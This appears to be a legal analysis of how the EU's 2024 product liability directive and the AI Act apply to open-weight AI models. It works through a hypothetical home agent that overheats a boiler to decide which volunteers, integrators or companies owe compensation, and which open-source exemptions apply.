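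A court could instead require both development and supply to be non-commercial. Under a similar rule in the 1985 product liability directive, a producer escaped liability only by showing that it had not made the product for an economic purpose and had neither made nor distributed it in the course of business. Such a test would exempt very little open-source software, because companies pay many of the people who write it. It would also conflict with recital 14, under which developing or contributing to open-source software does not amount to making it available on the market.

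The most workable interpretation looks at how each defendant supplied the software. Recital 14 explains the exclusion on the ground that software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is "by definition not placed on the market", and the definition of placing on the market depends on supply. Under this interpretation, the company's engineers only contributed to the model, and the foundation supplied it outside a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that legislators signed on the same day as the directive, supports this interpretation. Under its recitals, funding or contributions from manufacturers do not on their own make an open-source project commercial.

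Companies could easily abuse this interpretation if courts looked only at whose name is on the repository. If the company decides what the foundation releases and when, a court may well find that the company is the real supplier. Having the company's trademark on the model adds to that risk, because Article 4(10) counts anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it as a manufacturer.

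### The signs of a commercial activity

Under Article 4(7), a supplier makes a product available on the market by providing it to users or distributors in the EU as part of its commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Article 4(8) defines placing on the market as the first such supply. Article 4(9) defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. A hotel that builds its own boiler agent from volunteers' weights might put the agent into service when it switches it on, without supplying the software to anyone.

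None of these provisions defines "commercial activity", so the recitals are needed to interpret it. Charging a price for the software makes the release commercial. Recital 14 does not address free downloads with paid support, a common way to fund open-source work. The Cyber Resilience Act treats paid support as a possible sign of commercial activity if the charges do more than recover costs. A court could apply that test to the directive, although the Act regulates security rather than compensation for victims.

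Even if the publisher charges no price, the directive applies if it supplies software in exchange for personal data and uses the data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Digital Content Directive has almost the same condition. A model that runs on the user's own computer need not send any data to the publisher, so many open releases don't meet this condition. The risk is greater where people must enter a name and email address before downloading. If the publisher uses the addresses to advertise its hosted service, the download no longer counts as free for this purpose. Read literally, the condition would cover even a volunteer group that requires downloaders to give an email address for its newsletter.

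Uploading software to an open repository does not count as making it available on the market unless the publisher does so in the course of a commercial activity. The choice of website is weak evidence of commercial activity, because volunteers upload to Hugging Face as well as companies that do so as part of their business.

Under Recital 14, the supply of open-source software by non-profit organisations is also "in principle" not business-related, unless it occurs in the course of a commercial activity. The qualification is circular, but it shows that legal form is not decisive, so a charity that sells licences is engaged in commerce, at least for that software.

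The hardest cases involve free supply with a business purpose. Recital 26 applies the directive to products given away in a sponsoring campaign and to products made for a publicly funded service, because such supply still has "an economic or business character". Recital 14, which explains when open-source software is commercial, mentions only supply in exchange for a price or personal data. It is unclear whether these are the only two cases or whether the broader test in recital 26 also applies to open source. The explanatory memorandum to the German bill repeats the two examples without resolving the point.

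### A university, a foundation and a company

A university research group that publishes weights alongside a paper, under an open licence and free of charge, should fall outside the directive. The exclusion's stated aim is to avoid hampering "innovation or research". Public funding for the research does not by itself make the release a commercial supply.

Using the model to deliver a public service can lead to liability even if the service is free to users. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish public hospital prepared a donated kidney for transplant with a defective fluid, which made the kidney unusable. The hospital's owner argued that the fluid had no economic purpose because taxes paid for the treatment and the patient paid nothing. The Court of Justice rejected this defence under the 1985 directive, and recital 26 now contains the same idea. A university hospital that builds a diagnostic tool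 from the research group's weights could therefore face strict liability even if the research group does not. The research group's position is weaker if it also sells licences to the model or releases it under a contract with a company.

A foundation funded by general donations from sponsors also has a good case. The "sponsoring campaign" in recital 26 seems to mean a business that gives products away to promote itself, rather than a non-profit that receives sponsorship. The foundation's case depends on what sponsors get for their money. If they pay for early access to corrected versions, the payment begins to look like a price. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, donations that exceed a project's costs can indicate a commercial activity, but accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not.

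The company in variant C gives its weights away and sells hosted access to the same model. Its best argument for exemption is that it did not ask the injured user for money or data, and that the hosting contract is a separate supply to someone else. It could also argue that the free copies compete with its hosting service.

The injured user would reply that free weights bring developers to the company's products and advertise its name, so the release is part of the business. The user seems to have the stronger case. Article 4(7) expressly includes supply free of charge, and that phrase would have little effect for open-source software if only charging a price or collecting personal data made a release commercial. The Cyber Resilience Act also lists earning money from other services through a software platform as a sign of commercial activity. A company in this position should expect strict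 liability to apply, although it can reasonably contest the point until the Court of Justice decides it.

The business motive is harder to find when a company publishes an abandoned research model unrelated to anything it sells. A general benefit to its reputation might be enough under recital 26, but then almost no company could use the exclusion.

The directive does not cover the volunteers in variants A, B and D, because they charge nothing, collect no data and have no related business. It does cover the integrator in B and the small firm in D, because they sell their products. According to Recital 15, an integrator can be liable for a defect in the volunteers' software even though the volunteers are not.

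### Which releases are recent enough

A product comes under the directive only if its first commercial supply or use in the EU happened later than 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern products from before that date under Article 21. Taken literally, these provisions leave out a product released on 9 December. The German government's bill closed this gap by applying the old German act up to and including 8 December and the new one from 9 December.

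A user injured by an older commercial model has a harder case. The 1985 directive does not mention software, and recital 3 of its successor refers to legal uncertainty about what counts as a product. The old rules also do not treat lost data as damage in its own right, so the claim for the 3,000 euros spent on recovering files would probably fail.

AI companies update their models often, so the date of the first release may not determine which rules apply. According to the memorandum to the German bill, software released before 9 December 2026 does not come under the new act when it is updated, unless the update is a substantial modification, which makes it a new product. Product safety law determines what is substantial. If it sets no threshold, then under Article 4(18) the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk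 assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk.

The table applies this to an invented series of releases by the company in variant C, assuming that the company supplies them commercially and that product safety law sets no other threshold.

| Release | Directive that probably applies |
|---|---|
| June 2026: first version of the model | 1985 |
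| January 2027: patch that corrects spelling errors in the model's replies | 1985 |
| March 2027: unforeseen update that lets the model control boilers | 2024 |
| September 2027: new model trained from scratch | 2024 |

Retraining can be hard to classify. A company that retrains a model only to make it more polite may accidentally weaken its safety training, as in the research that Özcan and colleagues cite. This raises the risk, but the company can argue that the model's performance and purpose haven't changed. Under Recital 39, which is broader than Article 4(18), a changed risk profile is sufficient, but the article prevails if the two conflict. Recital 40 applies the same principles to changes from an AI system's continuous learning.

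It is also uncertain whether an old model becomes a new product each time somebody downloads it. The Commission's *Blue Guide* on EU product rules treats each physical item as placed on the market separately, so a kettle made to an old design can still be a new product. If courts treated downloads the same way, a copy of the June 2026 model downloaded in 2027 could fall under the new directive. But the German memorandum seems to assume that a publisher places a software version on the market only once. A cautious company would assume that the new rules may apply to anything it still offers for download after the deadline.

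These dates matter less for volunteers, who never place their model on the market. If an integrator builds a volunteer's 2025 weights into an app and first sells the app in 2027, the relevant date is 2027.

### How member states have implemented the exclusion

A directive needs national legislation before one private party can rely on it against another. In Germany, the Bundestag was due to vote on the act on 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The act covers apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to a German technology site (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

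Section 2 of the government's February 2026 bill defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business activity. The drafters kept the directive's "or" in "developed or supplied", and the memorandum does not explain it.

The bill repeats the exclusion in section 4, which concerns components, because a component's maker can be liable under that section even if the component is not itself a product. The definition in section 2 alone would therefore not have protected volunteers whose model ends up in somebody else's app.

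A difference in wording between the directive and the German bill could matter to hobbyists who use restrictive licences. The directive protects a manufacturer that did not place the product on the market, a term that requires a commercial activity. Section 9 of the bill protects a manufacturer that did not put the product "in Umlauf" (into circulation), which the bill does not define. The memorandum connects this defence with products that a third party took from the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, which does not describe a hobbyist who deliberately uploaded a model. German courts should interpret the act in line with the directive, but it is safer for the hobbyist to use an open licence and rely on section 2.

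Article 3 forbids member states from adopting stricter or milder rules than the directive's, except where the directive allows it. Germany could not, for example, exempt every start-up that publishes open weights or cap the damages such a company owes. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government to monitor the act's effects and to seek any corrections at EU level.

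The directive's ban on diverging national rules applies only within the directive's scope, as the German government acknowledges in its memorandum. Non-commercial open-source software falls outside that scope, so a member state could probably make volunteers strictly liable under its own law, although this would defeat the purpose of the exclusion. The Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), where it let French law impose strict liability for damage to business property, which the 1985 directive did not cover. Germany has not introduced such liability for open-source software.

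Austria is late in implementing the directive. Its draft act was open for consultation until 12 November 2026, and parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An Austrian user injured by a commercial model released after the deadline cannot sue the publisher under the directive itself. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the current act defines a product as a movable physical thing, which is hard to read as including a download. The user might instead claim compensation from the Austrian state for failing to implement the directive on time.

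## Working out who pays under EU product liability

A claimant under the 2024 directive must prove damage that the directive covers, a defect in a product and a causal link between the two. Any natural person can claim, so a house guest who never saw the licence has the same rights as the user. A health insurer that paid for a claimant's treatment can also sue if national law or a contract transfers the claim to it. The examples below assume that every commercial product in the chain reached the market on or after 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 closed a one-day gap in the original wording by including 9 December itself.

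### Which losses count

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The 40,000 euros for the user's injuries qualifies. Whether the user can also recover a sum for pain and suffering depends on national law.

The 3,000 euros for recovering the files qualifies too, because recital 20 includes the cost of restoring data. Data used even partly for work is excluded, so a freelancer could not claim for client invoices kept among the files. Property is excluded only if its owner used it exclusively for work. The law professor Gerhard Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, expects claims for data to have almost no practical importance, because losing private files rarely costs money and German law does not compensate for their sentimental value. The running example is an exception because the specialist charged for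 recovering the files.

The 8,000 euros sent to the wrong account is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from an injury, damaged property or lost data. Under recital 24, such a loss does not by itself trigger liability. Wagner defends the exclusion, arguing that product liability would otherwise undercut the way contracts allocate risk and allow claims by people harmed only indirectly. This is a good reason to refuse compensation for a supplier's lost profits, but it is less convincing for a consumer whose agent paid a stranger. The directive excludes both losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling agents under their own brand are therefore liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

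The user might avoid the exclusion if the mistaken payment resulted from a covered kind of damage, because Article 6(2) covers all material losses resulting from such damage. If the agent had corrupted the user's saved list of account numbers and paid the wrong person as a result, the user could argue that the loss of the 8,000 euros resulted from the corrupted data. In the running example, the payment was a separate mistake, so at most 43,000 of the 51,000 euros is recoverable.

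The 1985 directive deducted 500 euros from property claims and let member states cap a producer's total liability. The new directive allows neither.

### When an AI product is defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter whether a particular user trusted the agent too much. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and which other products they would connect to it. A home agent will foreseeably control other companies' appliances, so its manufacturer has to allow for how those appliances respond.

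Strict liability does not make a manufacturer pay for every accident. Wagner argues that in design cases, a court ends up asking which precautions a reasonable manufacturer would have taken beforehand, which is close to a negligence test. The manufacturer's diligence is irrelevant mainly when an item departs from its specifications, like a bottle with a flaw in the glass. Not all courts judge designs this way. France's highest civil court, for example, has refused to weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks when deciding whether it was defective.

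Faults in AI models mostly resemble design faults, because every copy of the weights is the one the publisher meant to release. If other courts follow Wagner, much of the dispute over the boiler will be about whether a practical safeguard existed. A fixed temperature limit in ordinary code outside the model would be an obvious candidate.

A warning does not make a defective product safe. Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A statement that a model "may produce unsafe outputs" therefore gives the publisher little protection, and an "as is" clause gives even less. A clear statement of the model's purpose protects the publisher more. If a company releases a model for analysing historical texts and supplies no tools for controlling appliances, it can argue that running a boiler was not a foreseeable use. A company that advertises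 its model for home control cannot make that argument, even if it adds a warning. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as misuse that results from lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible if that behaviour causes harm. Suppose an agent records that the household likes hot baths and raises the water temperature a little each week. The manufacturer cannot excuse itself by showing that nobody programmed the final setting. Downloaded weights do not usually change with use, but the software around them may store memories that change what the agent does.

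Breaking a legal rule makes a product defective only if the rule concerns safety. In Wagner's example, a manufacturer is not liable for a collision just because its diesel car exceeds emission limits. Similarly, a publisher that breaks one of the AI Act's documentation duties is not automatically liable for the burns. Publishers can also improve their models without conceding that the old ones were defective, because under Article 7(3) releasing a better version is not enough to prove a defect.

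### Why the integrator pays for the volunteers' mistake

The manufacturer of a finished product is liable under Article 8(1) for defects in the components that it built in or allowed others to add. The manufacturer of a defective component is normally liable as well. In variant B, however, the volunteers never placed their component on the market, so under recital 15 the injured person can claim from the integrator but not from them. The integrator cannot avoid liability by arguing that the faulty part was free or that somebody else trained it.

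Wagner concludes that the open-source exclusion protects certain people rather than a type of software. The volunteers face no strict liability for weights they give away, but a company that sells those weights in an app is fully liable for them. This fits what Wagner sees as the reform's guiding principle, that liability should follow control over the risk. The integrator decided to connect the model to a boiler and could have tested the combination or limited the temperature, while the volunteers may not have known that the app existed.

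The exclusion is meant to protect innovation, but Wagner doubts that it achieves much, because non-commercial suppliers would be outside the directive anyway and national law still allows fault claims against them.

If the integrator instead uses free weights from a company such as the one in variant C, and that company's release was commercial, both businesses are liable. The company can be liable even if it never agreed to this particular app. Wagner reads Article 8(1) as protecting suppliers of connected services when others integrate their work without consent, but an open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance. Under recital 36, a component's manufacturer can also be liable even for an uncontrolled integration if the component is itself a product.

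The company has a better defence in Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component manufacturer if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the model output a water temperature of 50 degrees and the integrator's code set the boiler to 80, the company is not liable.

### When retraining makes someone a manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. The test for a substantial modification also decides whether an update creates a new product. A firm that retrains another company's customer-service chatbot to operate boilers probably meets this test, because the model gains an unforeseen purpose and a new hazard.

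A firm that only compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware probably does not become liable as its manufacturer, but putting its own name on the model can make it liable, however little it changed.

Hobbyists are outside these rules. Wagner gives the example of an enthusiast who turns a small car into a sports car and later sells it. The enthusiast is liable only under national law because the sale is not part of a business. The same applies to a person who retrains a model as a hobby and uploads the result for free.

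Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A garage that tuned an engine can easily show this if the brakes fail. Retraining a model may change parameters that serve many tasks, so it is hard to identify an unaffected part. The modifier could run the original weights on the same instructions and show that they also overheat the boiler. That would be good evidence that the defect existed before the retraining, but a court might not accept it as proof that the defect relates to an unaffected part.

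The small firm in variant D probably cannot use this defence. The directive defines a substantial modification as a change to a product already on the market or in service, and the volunteers' model was neither in the directive's sense. On a literal reading, the firm is therefore the model's manufacturer, not a modifier under Article 8(2), because it developed the version it sells and was the first to place it on the market. As the manufacturer, it is liable whether or not its retraining was substantial, and whether the firm or the volunteers introduced the defect.

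This leaves the firm worse off than a competitor that retrained weights a company had already placed on the market. A court might extend the modifier's defence to the firm out of fairness. But if the defence succeeded, nobody would be strictly liable for the volunteers' defect in a product that a business sold. Recital 15 avoids that result when an integrator uses the volunteers' software.

### When the publisher is outside the EU

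A user can sue a foreign manufacturer under the directive, but may struggle to enforce a judgment if the company has no assets in the EU. Article 8(1)(c) therefore adds defendants based in the EU, including the importer and any authorised representative. An authorised representative is a person with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. If neither exists in the EU, a fulfilment service provider can be liable. This is a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for a product it does not own.

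These categories suit physical goods better than downloads. An EU reseller that sells a foreign company's agent is an importer, but when a user downloads the agent directly from the company, no importer is involved. A website that serves the file does not warehouse or package anything in the ordinary sense. An authorised representative is a more likely defendant, but Wagner warns that many represent numerous foreign manufacturers and may be unable to pay. He suggests that national law could require them to carry insurance.

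If the user cannot identify any of these defendants in the EU, a distributor of the product becomes liable unless it names one of them or its own supplier within a month of the user's request. Article 8(4) extends this rule to an online platform that acts only as an intermediary, provided the platform lets consumers make contracts with traders and gives the average consumer the impression that it supplies the product itself or controls the trader who does. This is narrower than the European Parliament's summary of the directive, which describes platforms as liable like any other business "if they act like one". A model repository that clearly shows who uploaded each model should not meet the Article 8(4) test.

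A foreign company that offers its weights for direct download may therefore owe compensation without anyone in the EU also being liable. Wagner sees no strong reason to extend platform liability further, since a customer who knowingly deals with an offshore seller cannot expect a domestic defendant. However, users who download a model through a repository may not know where its publisher is based.

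### Getting the evidence

Open weights help the claimant because an expert can download the same version of the model, connect it to a test boiler and try to reproduce the accident. With a hosted model, the provider may have replaced the version involved by the time the case reaches court. Reproducing the accident is still difficult, because a model may respond differently to the same instruction and the household's settings may have mattered.

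Under Article 9, once the claimant has made the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The integrator in variant B might have to produce its boiler tests and complaints from other customers. Under recital 42, it may also have to compile new documents from the information it holds. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. A defendant can ask for evidence too, so the user may have to hand over the instructions given to the agent.

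Article 9 does not apply to the volunteers in variants B and D, because they are not defendants, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The integrator cannot disclose training records that it never received. The user may therefore be suing over a defect whose origin is recorded only in files held by non-parties.

Presumptions reduce this difficulty. Under a presumption of defectiveness, the court treats the product as defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. Article 10(2) applies this presumption if the defendant withholds evidence it must disclose, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks the logging capability required by law.

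It also applies if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes. An agent that heats bathwater to 80 degrees after a request for a warm bath looks like an obvious malfunction. The case of the deleted files is less clear, because the user may have told the agent to free up space.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. For example, burns are typical when an agent's defect is that it overheats water.

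The broadest presumption, in Article 10(4), applies when a case is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or causal link, despite disclosure. If the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. Under Recital 48, machine learning is a source of such complexity, and the claimant is not expected to explain how an AI system works internally.

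The directive does not define "likely". Wagner proposes a probability above 50%. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the agent caused the overheating and a 40% chance that a broken thermostat did. On Wagner's reading, the presumption in Article 10(4) would let the claim succeed even in a country that normally requires a high degree of probability. The defendant may rebut the presumption, perhaps with logs showing that the agent sent the right command. Wagner expects that defendants will contest the probability itself, so that whether the presumption applies will usually decide the case.

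### Whether a publisher still controls weights it cannot update

Under Article 11, a defendant is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. This defence rarely helps a publisher of weights, because the file stays the same after the download. If an unaltered copy overheats boilers today, it almost certainly had that tendency when it was released. The defence is more useful when somebody else retrained the model or distributed a corrupted copy.

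Under Article 11(2), however, the manufacturer loses the defence if the defect results from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification "within the manufacturer's control". Article 4(5) defines control broadly. A manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can supply updates.

An open-source licence authorises everyone to modify the software. Under a literal reading of the definition of manufacturer's control, the publisher would therefore control every retrained version, including ones it has never heard of, and be liable for defects that strangers introduced. Those strangers would not be liable as modifiers, because Article 8(2) covers only changes made outside the manufacturer's control.

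That cannot be the intended result. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to connecting a component merely by making the connection possible or failing to prohibit it. Recital 50 gives the contrasting example of a television company that presents another firm's video app as part of its television. A court should therefore look for approval of a particular modification. A company that lists a partner's retrained model on its own page as an official version may well have given that approval, but a general permission in a licence should not be enough.

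Updates are a harder case because a publisher can post corrected weights but cannot install them on other people's computers or replace the copies that others have compressed and uploaded elsewhere. The definition requires only the ability to "supply" updates, which a company with an active download page seems to have. Recital 51 excuses the manufacturer where the supply or installation of an update is beyond its control, as when the product's owner does not install one. The company in variant C is thus in a good position if it posts and announces a fix, but in a much worse one if it learns of a new danger and does nothing.

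Recital 51 also states that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, which puzzles Wagner. Users cannot use the directive to demand an update, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one must pay for the resulting harm.

The development risk defence also depends on control. It applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The publisher's own knowledge is irrelevant. Under recital 52, the relevant time is when the product was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a company releases a model in 2027, researchers publish a test in 2029 that reveals a hidden defect, and the accident happens in 2030. The company can rely on the state of knowledge in 2027 if it lost control when the user downloaded the file, but the defence probably fails if its ability to post a fix counts as control.

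The boiler fault is a poor case for this defence anyway, since a simple trial with a boiler would probably have revealed it. Article 18 also lets member states restrict the defence. They can keep existing exceptions to it and introduce new ones for specific categories of products, if the public interest justifies them.

### Sharing the bill

If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the integrator in variant B built its app on weights from the company in variant C, and both are liable. The user can collect the 43,000 euros from either business, but only once. If the integrator pays and a national court holds the company 60% responsible, the integrator can recover 25,800 euros from the company.

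Under Article 12(2), a small software company can avoid this second claim if the integrator has agreed by contract to waive it. The company must have been a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. The EU defines this as having fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large developer cannot qualify by publishing through a small subsidiary. With a valid waiver, the integrator bears the whole 43,000 euros. Recital 54 justifies such waivers on the ground that the integrator is liable to the injured person anyway.

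It is uncertain whether an "as is" clause is a sufficient waiver. The MIT text excludes liability for "any claim", and an integrator that accepted the licence has arguably agreed to that. But Article 12(2) requires an agreement to waive the right of recourse, which the MIT text does not mention. A small company would be safer adding an express waiver of that right. A large publisher gets no protection from Article 12(2) and must rely on whatever effect national law gives its clause between businesses. The volunteers don't need a waiver against recourse under the directive, because Article 14 allows recourse only against businesses that are liable under Article 8.

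None of these arrangements affects the injured person's claim, which Article 15 protects even if the user read and accepted an "as is" clause.

The user's own carelessness can reduce the award. Suppose the company in variant C had announced an update that fixed the boiler problem, the user had ignored it, and a court held the user 25% responsible for the injuries. The 40,000 euros would fall to 30,000 and the total to 33,000. A third party's conduct does not reduce the award. If a criminal turned up the boiler by exploiting a security flaw that made the agent defective, the manufacturer would still owe the full amount.

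The user has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the damage, the defect and the business responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### The four variants

The table assumes that the model was defective and caused all the losses, that the boiler itself was sound, and that no defence applies.

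| Variant | Who is strictly liable | Recoverable under the directive | Not recoverable under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: volunteers to user | Nobody | 0 euros | 51,000 euros |
| B: volunteers' model in a company's app | The integrator | 43,000 euros | 8,000 euros |
| C: company's free weights | The company, if the release was commercial | 43,000 euros | 8,000 euros |
| D: volunteers' model retrained and sold | The small firm | 43,000 euros | 8,000 euros |

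Variant B is the simplest for the user, who has one defendant and does not need to know who trained the model. In Variant D, the firm is liable whether it or the volunteers introduced the defect, so the user does not have to work out who did. The firm's small size does not reduce what it owes the user.

Variant C is the least certain. If a court decides that the free weights were not part of a commercial activity, the recoverable sum falls from 43,000 euros to zero. The company could also argue that it supplied only a model and the user built the agent. If the user wrote the code connecting the model to the boiler, the defect may lie in that code. This argument fails if the company's download included a working home agent.

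In variant A, no business takes the integrator's place, because the volunteers are outside the directive and the user bought nothing from anyone else. The repository that hosted the files is an unlikely defendant because the volunteers are not traders and the user made no purchase through the site. The boiler's manufacturer would be liable only if the boiler itself was defective, for example because it lacked a cut-off that the public is entitled to expect.

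Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through special schemes when nobody is liable under the directive. It is doubtful whether this provision was meant for software that the directive excludes altogether. Without such a scheme, the user in variant A must prove fault under national law or bear the full 51,000 euros.

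## Deciding which EU AI Act duties an open release escapes

The EU AI Act has two open-source exemptions. The one for AI systems removes almost no duties, and the one for general-purpose AI models removes some paperwork.

A model is the trained part of the software. A system adds other components, such as a user interface, that let people use the model. A file of weights is therefore a model, while a web page demo or a home agent that a household can install and talk to is a system. A release that includes both has to satisfy both sets of rules.

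Most duties fall on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market under their own name. As in product liability, placing on the market requires a commercial activity, so these duties don't apply to some volunteers, even without an exemption.

However, a person can also become the provider of a system by putting it into service, and the Act's definition of that term does not mention commercial activity. It covers supplying a system for first use directly to a "deployer", someone who uses AI for more than personal, non-professional purposes. Volunteers who give a home agent to a household do not put it into service, but they might if they set it up for a care home.

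### What the exemption for systems leaves out

Article 2(12), reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way.

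An open-source spam filter probably fits none of these categories and is exempt. But the Act imposes very few duties for such a system anyway, mainly to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. An agent built on a language model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because it interacts with people and generates text.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers an ordinary image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

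Open-source generators get no exemption from this ban. Under Recital 12, however, when users get around the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable in view of its "release and distribution strategy". This gives open-source providers some leeway, because once they have given the files away they can do little more than publish a safer version, while a company that hosts its own generator can block an abusive user.

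An agent that controls a boiler is harder to classify. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that comes under certain EU safety laws and needs a third-party assessment. Gas boilers are among those products. Under the omnibus, a system used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety is.

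The risk of scalding is a strong argument against any claim by a manufacturer that the agent built into its boilers is there for convenience. An agent that the user downloads separately is harder to describe as a component of the boiler, so the volunteers in variant A have probably not released a high-risk system.

### Suppliers of open components

Article 25(4) requires a business that builds a high-risk system and each of its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will provide. The article exempts anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components available to the public under an open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

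If a company builds a general-purpose model made by volunteers into a high-risk medical device, Article 25(4), read literally, requires a written agreement between the company and the volunteers, who may never have heard of that company. The European Union made this problem more serious in the omnibus by naming AI models among the things supplied and adding fines for breaches of the article.

A court could hold that someone who posts a file publicly does not "supply" it to a particular integrator, but that reading would leave the exemption for open components with no purpose, because public posting would never trigger the duty.

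It is also uncertain whether the exemption covers a narrow model, such as one that only reads X-rays. The omnibus added AI models to the duty but not to the list of exempt items. That list does include components, though, and a model inside a larger system is a component in the ordinary sense of the word. The article also excludes general-purpose models from the exemption, which would hardly be necessary if no model could qualify.

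Anyone who turns somebody else's ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must then help them with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change the system in this way. A publisher can put that statement in its documentation. Writing it into the licence as a prohibition is riskier, because the licence may then no longer count as open-source.

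### What the exemption for models removes

The Act's separate rules for models apply only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters. The figure is only an indication. A model trained with ten times as much computation is still outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech. A model that could only operate boilers would also be outside them, whatever its licence.

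The European Commission's *Article 53* page currently lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from two of them, and Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
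| Information for integrators | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Open-release providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because publishing weights does not reveal what the developer trained them on. The policy must respect rightholders who have reserved their work from data mining. Exempt providers must also cooperate with the authorities.

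Recital 102 justifies the exemption on the grounds that open releases are transparent and valuable for research and innovation. Transparency is a fair reason to drop documentation duties, but a less convincing one for the information owed to integrators, who cannot learn a model's weaknesses from its weights. It is no reason to drop the duty to assess and reduce serious risks, because publishing a model does neither.

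Models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model has reached or will reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, which can be before training has finished. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

A publisher above the threshold can try to recover the exemption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The comparison is with current models, so a model that would have led the field a few years ago may no longer match them. The publisher has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that it is absent.

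### Which licences qualify

To be exempt, a model must have an open-source licence, and its publisher must make public its weights and information about its architecture and how to use it. The Act does not require the publisher to release the training code or data. An open-weight release can therefore qualify under the Act even if it does not meet the product liability directive's requirement of open source code.

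Under the guidelines, the licence must give people four freedoms:

- **Access.** Anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The publisher may verify users for safety or security reasons if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- **Use.** The publisher does not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for using it.
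- **Modification.** Anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution.** People can pass on the original or an altered version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the authors.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet these conditions. A copyleft licence can too, because the European Commission accepts licences that require anyone redistributing the model to use the same or comparable terms.

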